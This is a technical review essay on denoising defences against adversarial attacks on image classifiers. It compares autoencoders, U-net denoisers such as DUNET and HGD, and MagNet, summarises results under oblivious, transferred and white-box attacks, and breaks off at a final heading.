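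A small error left by a denoiser can do more harm than a large one. Suppose each layer of a simplified classifier doubles any change along one direction and halves any change along another, while the responses to the clean image stay the same size. After five layers, a change of 1 in the first direction has grown to 32, and a change of 20 in the second has shrunk to about 0.6. A denoiser that leaves the first change has a much lower pixel error than one that leaves the second, but it distorts the classifier's output far more.

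A loss that compares pixels treats both directions alike, so DUNET was not trained to prioritise removing the part of the noise that mattered most. Liao and colleagues' main proposal was to train the same network to match the classifier's responses instead, which raised accuracy under attack considerably.

### How much of the attack gets through the narrow layer

Error amplification may explain why the autoencoder did better against oblivious attacks. The autoencoder's narrow layer may destroy the direction of the attack and replace it with blur, which the classifier tolerates better. This is an inference, because Liao and colleagues published layer-by-layer measurements for DUNET but not for the autoencoder.

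The autoencoder's pixel error was 0.0360 on both clean images and large oblivious attacks, but accuracy fell from 58.3% to 36.7%. This indicates that something harmful passed through the narrow layer without changing the average pixel error. The constant error therefore does not prove that the layer removed the perturbation, since two pictures can be equally far from the clean original and still differ from each other.

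Some of the attack's direction also seems to have survived the autoencoder's narrow layer, though probably weakened. Large transferred attacks, computed on Inception v4, left a slightly higher pixel error than large oblivious ones, computed on Inception v3, yet accuracy was 12.1 points higher under the transferred attacks. If the narrow layer had reduced both to undirected blur, the oblivious attacks should have done no more damage than the transferred ones.

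Other defences also seem to weaken or divert perturbations more often than they undo them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how several image-cleaning methods respond to small changes in their input. Cleaning fully removes a perturbation's effect in relatively few regions of these maps, and in many more it smooths the perturbation or redirects it in a consistent direction. The autoencoder may do something similar, which would fit both its robustness to small attacks and its losses under large ones.

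### DUNET subtracts too little noise

DUNET's lateral connections may explain less of its failure against oblivious attacks than the comparison suggests. Liao and colleagues plotted the noise that DUNET predicted against the noise the attack had added, and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that DUNET removed the whole perturbation on average, but the slope was below 1, so it removed only part.

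In a follow-up test, Liao and colleagues doubled DUNET's noise estimate before subtracting it, without retraining the network. This brought the slope close to 1, so the original slope must have been about one half. Accuracy under oblivious attacks rose from 20.0% to 40.7% at a limit of 4, and from 13.8% to 50.8% at a limit of 16. Under transferred attacks, it rose to 70.9% and 67.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.7%.

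With this one change, DUNET beat the autoencoder in every test except small oblivious attacks, where the autoencoder still led by 51.4% to 40.7%. Under large oblivious attacks, DUNET was now 14.1 points ahead. Its features evidently contained enough information to locate much of the noise, but training had made its corrections too small. A network estimating an uncertain amount of noise can often lower its average pixel error by underestimating it, but a strong attack is still strong after only half of its noise is removed.

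Doubling the estimate is a crude fix because it also doubles every mistake, which would explain the loss of clean accuracy. Liao and colleagues concluded that the low slope accounted for only some of DUNET's weakness, since the same network did even better when they trained it on the classifier's responses.

### Lateral connections or the shortcut

DUNET's lateral connections and its shortcut from input to output could each let an attack through. The supplementary results include an unexplained third denoiser, whose pixel errors suggest that it is a U-net without the shortcut. If so, lateral connections alone were enough to let oblivious attacks through, because accuracy with this denoiser was about 16% at a limit of 4 and 15% at a limit of 16. On clean images its accuracy was 76.2%, half a point below that of the undefended classifier.

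Work on other purifiers, networks that clean an image before classification, suggests that the shortcut may explain the result. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) presents a purifier with no direct connection from input to output. Such connections usually help to restore images, but its designers left them out because they feared that one would reintroduce adversarial noise.

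*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports a test of this idea. Its purifier adds random noise to an image and then removes the noise in one step, using a standard formula that includes a weighted copy of the noisy input. On 500 ImageNet images, dropping the copy left clean accuracy stable and improved robust accuracy under 100-step projected gradient descent at 8/255, probably because the copy carries some of the attack. This purifier works differently from DUNET, so the result shows that a shortcut can do harm but not how much harm DUNET's shortcut did.

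### One classifier and familiar attacks

Liao and colleagues compared the two designs in front of a single classifier. The oblivious test attacks used the same methods, source models and range of perturbation sizes as the training attacks, so only the photographs were new. The transferred attacks added a new source model but no new method. The comparison therefore can't show which design works better against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

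The comparison also includes only one autoencoder, whose middle layer held about a third as many numbers as the image. A wider layer might have reduced clean accuracy less but let more of the attack through, and testing several widths would have shown how these effects trade off. A baseline using a plain blur that lowered clean accuracy to 58% would have shown whether the autoencoder had learned anything beyond discarding detail.

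The amount of training data could matter too. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (2025) analyses linear denoising autoencoders trained on random noise. Part of their test error, called the variance, comes from the particular choice of training examples. With a skip connection, the variance changes much more smoothly with the ratio of input dimensions to examples, especially when the model has slightly more parameters than it needs to fit its data. If deep denoisers behave similarly, the gap between the autoencoder and DUNET could change with the size of the training set, which was the same throughout this comparison.

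A later experiment filled one of these gaps for U-nets. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, tested a U-net and a variant called FusionNet in front of five classifiers. They used TinyImageNet and trained both denoisers on squared pixel error. They computed all the attacks from the gradients of ResNet-18, a separate, smaller network. The table gives accuracy under the stronger of two one-step attacks.

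| Classifier | No denoiser | U-net | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2-50 | 33.8% | 69.2% | 35.4 |
| DenseNet-201 | 32.0% | 60.2% | 28.2 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 34.2% | 61.3% | 27.1 |
| VGG-19 | 27.7% | 52.0% | 24.3 |
| SENet-154 | 35.1% | 56.6% | 21.5 |

The same denoiser helped one classifier much more than another, so results for Inception v3 alone may not apply to other classifiers. ResNet V2-50 may have benefited most because the attacks came from a smaller network of the same family, and Yoon and colleagues call for tests with other attackers. These figures also make the denoisers look better than they would on new images, because they come from training images, on which every classifier was more than 99% accurate without an attack. On new images under the same kind of attack, FusionNet raised Inception-ResNet V2's accuracy from 27.1% to 45.5%, compared with 82.0% on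 clean images.

Yoon and colleagues confirmed that the amount of noise does not determine how much an attack lowers accuracy. On new images, one attack with a squared error of 1.26 left accuracy at 76.4%, while another with a smaller error of 1.07 reduced it to 59.4%.

Yoon and colleagues found that, in most classifiers, the distance between the responses to clean and altered images stayed small through the convolutional layers and then jumped in the final layer. Liao and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements look different, but the two results do not contradict each other. Yoon and colleagues divided each distance by the number of responses in the layer, whereas Liao and colleagues divided by the size of the clean responses. If the final layer simply produced larger numbers, the distance would jump on the first measure but not on the second.

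Yoon and colleagues also measured the angle between the two sets of responses. The angle changed in the middle layers and fell almost to zero at the end of every classifier except ResNet V2-50. When they ended DenseNet-201 with a function that shrinks negative values, the final distance fell and the angle grew, but accuracy hardly changed. Neither distance nor angle can therefore replace accuracy, which depends only on whether the correct class still gets the highest score.

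### Later tests of each design

Many later designers accepted Liao and colleagues' argument against the narrow layer without repeating the comparison. Li and colleagues used a plain autoencoder on MNIST in their 2019 defence but switched to a U-net for harder datasets. In *Enhanced Countering Adversarial Attacks via Input Denoising and Feature Restoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also chose a U-net to avoid the bottleneck. In their main experiments, they compared it with several other defences, but not with a version without the lateral connections.

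The U-net system has a second U-net that repairs the classifier's internal features. On ImageNet, the two U-nets together raised ResNet-50's accuracy under a transferred one-step attack at 16/255 from 41.3% to 69.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 74.2% to 73.1%. In the same test, the purifier without a direct connection from input to output reached 62.1% under attack and 66.7% on clean images. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the direct connection.

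One of Li, Zhang and colleagues' results is suspicious. With the input denoiser alone on CIFAR-10, accuracy under one attack rose from 86.7% to 92.2% as the perturbation limit increased from 4 to 16, although a stronger attack should be harder to repair. Label leaking is a possible cause. They trained the denoiser with the correct labels, so it could have learned to detect traces of the label in the perturbation.

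Mandal (2023), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, used a U-shaped autoencoder on two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and added Gaussian noise to its encoded representation during training. Against projected gradient descent attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.15, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 4.2% to 94.1% on MNIST and from 29.4% to 72.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Mandal acknowledges the limitation that each model was prepared for one known type of attack.

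The attack on Fashion-MNIST also seems to have worked badly. Without a defence, accuracy was 29.6% at a limit of 0.10 and still 29.3% at 0.30, whereas a properly tuned attack should push it towards zero as the limit grows. The gain on Fashion-MNIST is therefore weaker evidence than the gain on MNIST, where undefended accuracy fell to 1.2% at the largest limit.

*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, October 2025) presented a denoiser built from transformer layers. The denoiser first uses a wavelet transform to split an image into coarse content and fine detail at three scales. Pramanick and colleagues found that most of the perturbation was in the fine detail, but that discarding this detail would lower accuracy on clean images because the classifier relies on it. Their network instead selects fine detail based on the coarse content, much like the gates that control lateral connections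 in some U-nets.

They trained the denoiser to minimise a smoothed version of absolute pixel error, then retrained the classifier on denoised images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet34 classifier at a test limit of 0.05 (about 13/255).

| Attack | Denoiser only | Denoiser and retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 71.7% | 84.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 74.8% | 83.3% |
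| Iterated, with momentum | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| Iterated | 73.3% | 83.9% |

Without any defence, the attack with momentum reduced accuracy to 1.3%, so the denoiser alone made a large difference. Retraining the classifier added another 8 to 15 points but is less convenient than leaving it unchanged. Pramanick and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 92.1% for the unprotected classifier, but not how much accuracy the defended system loses on clean images. They also do not describe any attack computed through the denoiser.

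In December 2025, Song and colleagues placed a single-layer autoencoder in front of an object detector, and it recovered much less. On their 999 test photographs, when roughly placed boxes counted as correct, the attack lowered the detector's score from 0.486 to 0.278 and the autoencoder raised it to 0.308, recovering about a seventh of the loss. When boxes had to be placed accurately, the attack lowered the score from 0.300 to 0.168, and the autoencoder lowered it further to 0.160.

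Song and colleagues attribute the second result to lost detail and suggest trying a U-net. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the lost detail directly by running clean photographs through the autoencoder. They also didn't test gradient-based attacks or attackers who know about the autoencoder. In *Adversarial Defense for Medical Images*, Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2025) likewise tested an autoencoder only on attacks that change a few pixels, and they warn that it may not withstand attacks on the whole image.

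No newer study has repeated Liao and colleagues' comparison with only the lateral connections changed. The closest is a CIFAR-10 test in *Diversity-enhanced reconstruction as plug-in defenders against adversarial perturbations*, published in September 2025. Its autoencoder takes up 7.13 megabytes and its U-net 2.26, yet the autoencoder reproduced images less faithfully and lowered classification accuracy. This supports the earlier finding that autoencoders lose useful detail, and shows that extra parameters don't necessarily restore it. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the lateral connections, because the U-net is a simplified design that treats different spatial frequencies separately, and the two networks had different training settings. It also doesn't explain why Liao and colleagues' autoencoder resisted oblivious attacks so much better than DUNET.

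## Can a different training loss stop the leftover noise from misleading the classifier?

A different loss can prevent most of the mistakes, as long as the attacker ignores the denoiser. Liao and colleagues kept DUNET's architecture and training images but trained the network to restore Inception v3's responses instead of the pixels. They called the new version a high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) and the old one a pixel-guided denoiser. Under small oblivious attacks, accuracy was 75.2% with the HGD and 20.0% with the pixel-guided denoiser.

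### Training on the classifier's responses

Each training step has four parts:

1. Pass the clean image x through the classifier and record its responses f_l(x) at a chosen layer l.
2. Pass the attacked image x′ through the U-net to get the denoised image x̂.
3. Pass x̂ through the same classifier and record f_l(x̂).
4. Adjust the U-net's weights to reduce the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of responses:

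L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

The classifier's weights stay fixed while the denoiser trains, but gradients still flow back through the classifier to the denoiser. Training therefore uses the same information as an attack, but to find corrections that bring the classifier's responses back towards the correct class rather than pixel changes that push them away from it.

This loss depends on how large a leftover change is when it reaches layer l. A small change that the classifier amplifies therefore produces a large loss, but the denoiser can leave in a change that the classifier damps without adding much to the loss.

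Liao and colleagues tried three versions:

| Version | What the loss measures | Needs true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-guided | Difference in the responses of the last convolutional layer | No |
| Logit-guided | Difference in the logits, the class scores before the final probabilities | No |
| Label-guided | The classifier's ordinary loss J(x̂, y) for the true label y | Yes |

A loss on the classifier's convolutional features gives the denoiser more detailed guidance, while a loss on its logits is closer to the classifier's decision. Both losses use the classifier's response to the clean image as their target, so they need no labels.

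In the four-number example, the label is the sign of the third number, but the worse classifier uses the sign of the sum of the third and fourth, and is right on 85% of clean inputs. A logit-guided denoiser has no loss if it restores that sum exactly, so the best it can do is bring back the classifier's original answers, including the 15% that are wrong. A label-guided denoiser could set the fourth number to zero and make the classifier right on every clean input. Neither loss depends on the first two numbers, which account for 91% of the variance, so a denoiser could replace them with random values and cause a huge pixel error without raising either loss.

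### Accuracy with each loss

Liao and colleagues tested HGD on the same images as the pixel-guided denoiser. They also tested ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacks computed on several models. They computed all the attacks without the denoiser.

| Defence | Clean | Oblivious, limit 4 | Oblivious, limit 16 | Transferred, limit 4 | Transferred, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
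| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided HGD | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided HGD | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Label-guided HGD | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

The logit-guided and pixel-guided denoisers differ only in their training loss, so the loss must account for the logit-guided version's gain of about 55 points under oblivious attacks. Measurements inside Inception v3 support this explanation. With the logit-guided version, errors were amplified much less, and the leftover change at the top layer was close to that caused by random noise.

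The three versions of HGD differ little, and Liao and colleagues chose the logit-guided one as their default because it balances accuracy on clean images and under attack. The label-guided version did best under oblivious attacks but worst on clean images. It scored higher under small oblivious attacks than on clean images, although an attack should not make classification easier. One possible reason is that the denoisers apparently never trained on clean images. Another is label leaking, since this version trained with the true labels.

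Multi-step attacks were still harder to defend against. In Liao and colleagues' supplementary results, the logit-guided version reached 74.2% accuracy under the one-step oblivious attack at a perturbation limit of 16, but only 64.1% under the four-step attack.

### How fair is the comparison with adversarial training?

The attacks labelled "oblivious" in the table target Inception v3, alone or in a group. The adversarially trained classifier has the same architecture but different weights, so these are transferred attacks against it. Liao and colleagues also attacked it directly, and its accuracy was 71.4% at a limit of 4 and 61.7% at 16. Both figures are slightly higher than in the table, although a direct attack should lower accuracy more than a transferred one. The classifier's gradients may have guided the direct attacks poorly, in which case its real robustness is lower than measured.

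Adding a logit-guided denoiser in front of the adversarially trained classifier raised these figures to 75.0% and 72.5% and left clean accuracy at 76.9%. The combination was only slightly better than the denoiser with ordinary Inception v3, so the gains from the two defences don't simply add together.

HGD's lead also depends on the attack. In a further test, Liao and colleagues computed transferred attacks on five models together:

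| Attack | No defence | Ensemble adversarial training | Logit-guided HGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, limit 4 | 54.5% | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| One step, limit 16 | 33.6% | 50.2% | 70.5% |
| Eight steps, limit 4 | 53.0% | 67.6% | 69.2% |
| Eight steps, limit 16 | 22.8% | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The conclusion that HGD still wins by a large margin holds only for the one-step attacks. Under the strongest attack, the difference was 0.1 points.

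HGD needed much less training than ensemble adversarial training. It took fewer than 30 passes through 210,000 attacked images, or about 6 million images in all, whereas ensemble adversarial training took about 200 passes through 1.2 million images, or 240 million. This comparison leaves out the initial training of Inception v3, but that is already done when the goal is to protect an existing classifier.

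### More noise in the picture

Liao and colleagues found that HGD's output differed more from the clean image, pixel by pixel, than the attacked image did.

On average, the pixel-guided denoiser subtracted too little noise and the logit-guided HGD subtracted too much. HGD's estimates were also widely scattered. For example, if an attack raises a red value from 120 to 124, a pixel-guided denoiser might subtract 2, leaving 122, while HGD might subtract 5 and overshoot to 119.

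Overshooting alone probably doesn't explain the extra noise. In this example, it leaves an error of only 1, while the attack caused an error of 4. Overshooting would make the pixel error larger than the attack did only if HGD subtracted more than twice the perturbation. Unless the average correction was that large, most of the extra noise must come from the scatter.

Liao and colleagues concluded that HGD protects the classifier by removing adversarial noise and by adding changes that make the image easier to classify. They therefore also call it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

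HGD's corrections correlate strongly with the perturbations, which is good evidence that it removes adversarial noise. It is less clear whether the changes it adds help. The loss does not penalise changes that the classifier ignores, so much of the extra noise could be harmless, like random values in the first two numbers of the example. HGD's changes slightly lowered accuracy on clean images, but on attacked images the added changes could still help by cancelling the effect of adversarial noise that HGD failed to remove.

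Overshooting might also help by moving the image further from the wrong class. In a linear model, subtracting more of the perturbation always raises the correct class's score relative to the wrong one, but deep networks are less predictable. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) subtracted projected gradient descent perturbations from clean CIFAR-10 images, which is equivalent to removing twice the perturbation from an attacked image. An undefended ResNet-18 labelled 89.9% of the results correctly, compared with 95.2% of the clean images. Overshooting by simply reversing the attack can therefore lower accuracy. HGD may avoid this because it learns its corrections from the classifier's responses.

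"Denoising" therefore only partly describes HGD, which restores the classifier's response but may make the image worse. This doesn't matter if only the classifier uses the output, but a person inspecting the image, or a program measuring something else in it, might be better off with the attacked version.

HGD's aim resembles that of the information bottleneck, which treats two images as equivalent if they imply the same label probabilities, however much their pixels differ. But HGD uses one classifier's responses in place of the true probabilities, so its loss doesn't penalise the denoiser for removing evidence that this classifier doesn't use. The loss also doesn't reward the denoiser for discarding information, so more than the classifier uses can pass through the lateral connections, and an attacker who knows about the denoiser may be able to exploit that.

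### Other classifiers and unseen classes

Liao and colleagues found that a denoiser trained using one classifier's responses can also protect another. They placed the HGD trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, which has a different architecture. The large attacks from their oblivious test set had reduced the ResNet's accuracy from 78.5% to 38.4%. The Inception v3 denoiser raised it to 71.7%, and one trained with the ResNet itself raised it to 72.9%. On clean images, the ResNet's accuracy was 77.4% with the Inception v3 denoiser and 78.4% with its own.

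These attacks targeted Inception v3 or a group of three models, so they were easier to repair than attacks computed on the ResNet alone would have been. Still, the result shows that HGD's corrections can help a classifier other than Inception v3. Adversarial perturbations often transfer between classifiers, and the corrections that counter them seem to transfer too.

*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) extends this to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. One of its attacks, computed on a ResNet-50 at a limit of 16/255, fooled two undefended transformers, ViT on 64.5% of images and ConViT on 58.5%. When HGD denoised the images first, these rates fell to 38.8% and 38.2%.

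However, a denoiser trained with one classifier can fail to work well with another. Liao and colleagues trained one denoiser with Inception v3 and another with the adversarially trained classifier, then averaged the two classifiers' scores. Accuracy under small oblivious attacks was 77.4% when each classifier received images only from its own denoiser, but 69.9% when both classifiers received images from both denoisers. The drop probably came from pairing Inception v3 with the other classifier's denoiser, because accuracy was 75.6% when both classifiers received images from Inception v3's denoiser alone. A robust classifier responds less to leftover noise, so a denoiser trained with it may learn to leave noise that misleads a more sensitive classifier.

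Liao and colleagues also trained a denoiser on images from 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. It raised the classifier's accuracy from 15.4% to 73.9% under small oblivious attacks and from 15.3% to 65.7% under large ones, so it had evidently done more than memorise what each class looks like. But the classifier, Inception v3, had trained on all 1,000 classes, so the test does not measure how well the denoiser works on objects that are also new to the classifier.

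### First place in a competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results of a contest that Google Brain organised at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. Entrants submitted attack and defence programs. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images, then ran the defences on the altered images. For each batch of 100 images, they limited the perturbation size to 4, 8, 12 or 16, chosen at random. The attackers had to fool unknown classifiers that they could not query.

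Liao and colleagues' team came first among 107 defence entries, with a system that labelled 95.3% of attacked images correctly. The runner-up managed 92.4%, and the organisers' best baseline, an adversarially trained classifier, managed 77.3%. The winning system took about 51 seconds per 100 images, compared with 87 to 129 for the next four entries.

The score reflects more than HGD's contribution. Liao and colleagues' entry averaged the logits of four classifiers, two of them adversarially trained, each with its own feature-guided denoiser. The training set also differed from that of the main experiments. It contained 14 versions of each photograph: the clean original, one with random noise and 12 attacked versions, all with a limit of 16. Many of the attacks targeted a group of eight public classifiers. The same team won the contest for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts,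 with an attack on nearly the same group. Other entrants probably used many of these classifiers too, so their attacks would have resembled those in the denoisers' training data.

An average over all the attacks also doesn't show how a defence performs against the worst ones. The organisers received 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones, which aim for a particular wrong label, and Kurakin and colleagues describe the targeted attacks as much weaker. The winning defence labelled only 11.8% of images correctly against its most damaging attack. The entry with the best worst-case result labelled 53.6% correctly, but came 24th overall with a score of 0.872. The winner was the better choice against a random attack from the contest, but not against an attacker who could find out which attack worked best.

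### Later denoisers that compare features

HGD needs access to the target classifier during training. Several later denoisers instead compare features from VGG, an older public classifier. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (2023) combines a pixel loss with differences in VGG features at several depths, because attacked and clean images can be very similar in pixels but very different in features.

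Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, applied the idea to a denoising autoencoder. The loss adds the squared differences in three layers of VGG-16 to the squared pixel error. The autoencoder compresses a 28 × 28 greyscale image to 32 numbers. Under 100-step projected gradient descent at a limit of 0.2, accuracy was 83.0% on MNIST, almost the same as HGD's 83.3%. On CIFAR-10 it was 38.5%, compared with 42.2% for HGD. The classifier gets 92.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so neither denoiser came close to restoring its accuracy. A feature loss can affect which details a small code keeps, but not how many it can hold. Sivamani assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence.

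The purifier in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* needs neither labels nor the target classifier. Each training attack adds slight noise to a clean image, then perturbs it to push its VGG features as far as possible from those of the clean image. The purifier learns to restore the clean image's features. Its loss combines the remaining feature difference with pixel error and a score from a second network trained to distinguish purified images from real ones. Training did not reach a useful solution without the feature loss, but removing the pixel loss made little difference.

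The same paper tested HGD against increasingly strong transferred attacks, which were computed on a group of models and had a perturbation limit of 16. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, so lower is better.

| Attack | HGD | VGG-based purifier |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| One step, smoothed gradient | 29.9% | 7.9% |
| Repeated, with momentum | 38.6% | 10.1% |
| Repeated, with momentum and smoothed gradient | 73.3% | 27.8% |
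| Repeated, with momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradient | 82.6% | 31.9% |

Momentum carries part of each step's direction into the next. Smoothing the gradient spreads the perturbation over neighbouring pixels, and this alone made the one-step attack six times as successful against HGD. HGD had trained on perturbations that can vary sharply from pixel to pixel, and it seems to have learned to recognise that pattern rather than adversarial noise in general.

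Attacks have improved since 2017, so HGD's results from that year overstate how well it resists transferred attacks today. In the 2026 tests by Liang and colleagues, several recent attacks fooled HGD on 56% to 76% of images at a limit of 16/255, though each was computed on one ordinary classifier without any knowledge of the defence.

### Pixel losses can work too

Although DUNET's pixel loss failed, a pixel loss doesn't have to leave enough noise to mislead the classifier. Chen and Lu trained a purifier called MAEP on absolute pixel error. During training they hid half of each attacked image, and the purifier had to clean the visible half and fill in the rest. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The attack targeted only the classifier, not the purifier, as in Liao and colleagues' tests. These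 figures can't be compared directly with HGD's because the classifier and attacks were different.

This fits the earlier finding that doubling DUNET's noise estimate recovered much of the lost accuracy. A different architecture or training method might make the corrections large enough without a new loss. Another option is to retrain the classifier on denoised images, as Pramanick and colleagues did.

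Chen and Lu also tried a loss that compares internal features, taken from the purifier's own encoder instead of a classifier. With this loss, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 38.2%, compared with 88.7% for MAEP. This result is not evidence against HGD's loss, because giving clean and attacked images similar encoder features doesn't ensure that the classifier will classify the decoder's output correctly.

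## Do these denoisers survive an attacker who knows about them?

Most of these denoisers fail against an attacker who knows about them. In white-box tests, where the attacker targets the denoiser and the classifier together, attacks have cut accuracy to about 0% for both denoising autoencoders and U-net denoisers. The exceptions, which were trained against attacks on the whole system, come close to the robustness of an adversarially trained classifier, but one lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 percentage points.

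### A combined network with its own weaknesses

The denoiser and the classifier form a single network, whose gradient follows from the chain rule. With x̂ = D(x) for the denoised image,

∇ₓ J(D(x), y) = D′(x)ᵀ ∇_x̂ J(x̂, y)

Here J is the classifier's loss, and D′(x) is a matrix measuring how strongly each value in the denoiser's output responds to each value in its input. An oblivious attacker leaves out D′(x). A denoiser that has learned to suppress perturbations in the directions of oblivious attacks will do well against those attacks, but a white-box attacker can look for perturbations in other directions that the denoiser passes on or even enlarges.

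The earlier example of four independent numbers shows how far the two tests can differ. The label is the sign of the third number, and the worse classifier uses the sign of the sum of the third and fourth. The attacker can change the input by a Euclidean length of at most 0.71. The best attack on the classifier alone changes both numbers by 0.5 and lowers accuracy to 37%. A three-number code sets the fourth number to zero, which removes half of that attack and raises accuracy to 62%. An attacker who knows about the code changes only the third number, by the full 0.71, and accuracy is 48%. The code's real gain is therefore 11 points, not the 25 measured by the oblivious test.

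A denoiser can also add weaknesses that the classifier did not have. In the version of the example where the denoiser predicts the third number partly from the first, a classifier that uses only the third number becomes sensitive to changes in the first, which lowers its accuracy by 5 points. A deep denoiser has many such links, and training on a fixed set of attacks does little to prevent them.

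### Smaller changes fool the stacked network

In 2014, Gu and Rigazio joined each of their MNIST classifiers to the autoencoder that had repaired nearly all oblivious attacks on it, then attacked the pair as one network. The table gives the average distortion of the attacks, which they define as the mean squared change per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. A lower figure means the network is easier to fool.

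| Classifier | Alone | With its autoencoder | Retrained with a smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| N200-200-10 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| AE400-10 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| ConvNet | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

With the autoencoder in place, the attacker needed 41% to 60% less distortion. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has more blind spots with respect to the labels because it learned without them. The autoencoders they trained on Gaussian noise had the same weakness, which Gu and Rigazio attribute to imperfect training.

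They concluded that robustness has to come from training the whole network to produce the right final answer. The last column shows their own method, which penalises each layer of the classifier for responding strongly to changes in its input. It raised the distortion needed for an attack by 8% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by up to half a point. The attacks still succeeded on every image, and the method loses the main convenience of a denoiser, which is that the owner doesn't have to retrain the classifier.

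### MagNet and its secret key

Meng and Chen themselves reported that *MagNet* is weak against white-box attacks. When they ran the Carlini and Wagner attack through the autoencoder as well as the classifier, every attacked image fooled the system. They argued that any defence would have the same weakness, because a defended classifier is itself a classifier, and adversarial examples exist for any classifier that does not match human judgement on every input.

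"MagNet: a Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples" argues that a defender can only make adversarial examples hard to find. The idea comes from cryptography, where a cipher's design is public and its security rests on a secret key. MagNet's equivalent of the key was a random choice among eight autoencoders. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 81% against an attacker who had to guess which autoencoder was in use.

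The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an eavesdropper learns nothing useful about a good cipher from a wrong key, whereas autoencoders that learned the same task from the same images tend to share weaknesses. The test with eight autoencoders was unlikely to expose these shared weaknesses, because each attack targeted a single autoencoder and went no further than needed to fool it. Meng and Chen did state that the defence depends on the assumption that an attacker cannot feasibly mislead all the autoencoders at once.

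Carlini and Wagner showed that the assumption fails the same year, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). They trained their own versions of MagNet's autoencoders without seeing the defender's. Perturbations that fooled their versions also fooled the original, including its detectors.

| Dataset | System | Attacks that succeeded | Average Euclidean length |
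|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Undefended | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

An attack counted as successful only if it produced one particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong label. MagNet forced the attacker to make perturbations 37% longer on MNIST and 50% longer on CIFAR-10. This differs from Gu and Rigazio's result, so a denoiser does not always make the combined network easier to fool. The protection is still slight, because a perturbation of length 0.45 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by about two 8-bit steps. Carlini and Wagner also had not tuned their attack, and they expected tuning to shorten the perturbations.

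The same paper covers APE-GAN, a denoiser trained against a second network that tries to tell its outputs from clean images. A white-box attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. Carlini and Wagner measured an average distance from the clean originals of 4.3 for the attacked images and 5.8 after APE-GAN had processed them, so under this attack the denoiser increased the distortion it was meant to remove.

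### HGD falls to zero

Liao and colleagues' HGD kept about 75% accuracy on ImageNet under small oblivious attacks. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reduced this to 0% with perturbations of at most 2/255, half the smallest limit Liao and colleagues had tested. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, also reached 0%, with a limit of 4/255, and could make the system give any wrong label they chose on every image. They attacked Liao and colleagues' released model with ordinary projected gradient descent, adapted only to include the denoiser.

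Uesato and colleagues describe the gap between the two kinds of result as obscurity:

obscurity = true adversarial risk − measured adversarial risk

The true risk is the average loss under the worst perturbation within the limit, and the measured risk is the average loss under the perturbations that a given attack finds. Obscurity is the gap between the two. For HGD it was 75 points of accuracy, a fall from 75% to 0%. The accuracy of PixelDefend, another defence that cleans images, fell from 75% to less than 10% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An adversarially trained classifier was originally measured at 47% under the same limit, and Uesato and colleagues could show only that its true accuracy was somewhat lower.

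They recommend asking, before running any test, whether it would find adversarial examples if the defended system had them. An oblivious test, in which the attacker doesn't know about the denoiser, often would not, because a classifier with a denoiser can have different weaknesses from the classifier alone.

Denoisers failed both with and without lateral connections. The failures include an autoencoder with a narrow code (Gu and Rigazio's), an autoencoder with no bottleneck (MagNet's for CIFAR-10) and a U-net (HGD). The tests used different datasets, classifiers and perturbation limits, so we can't tell from them whether a narrow layer at least makes a white-box attack harder.

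### Is security against an unaware attacker worth claiming?

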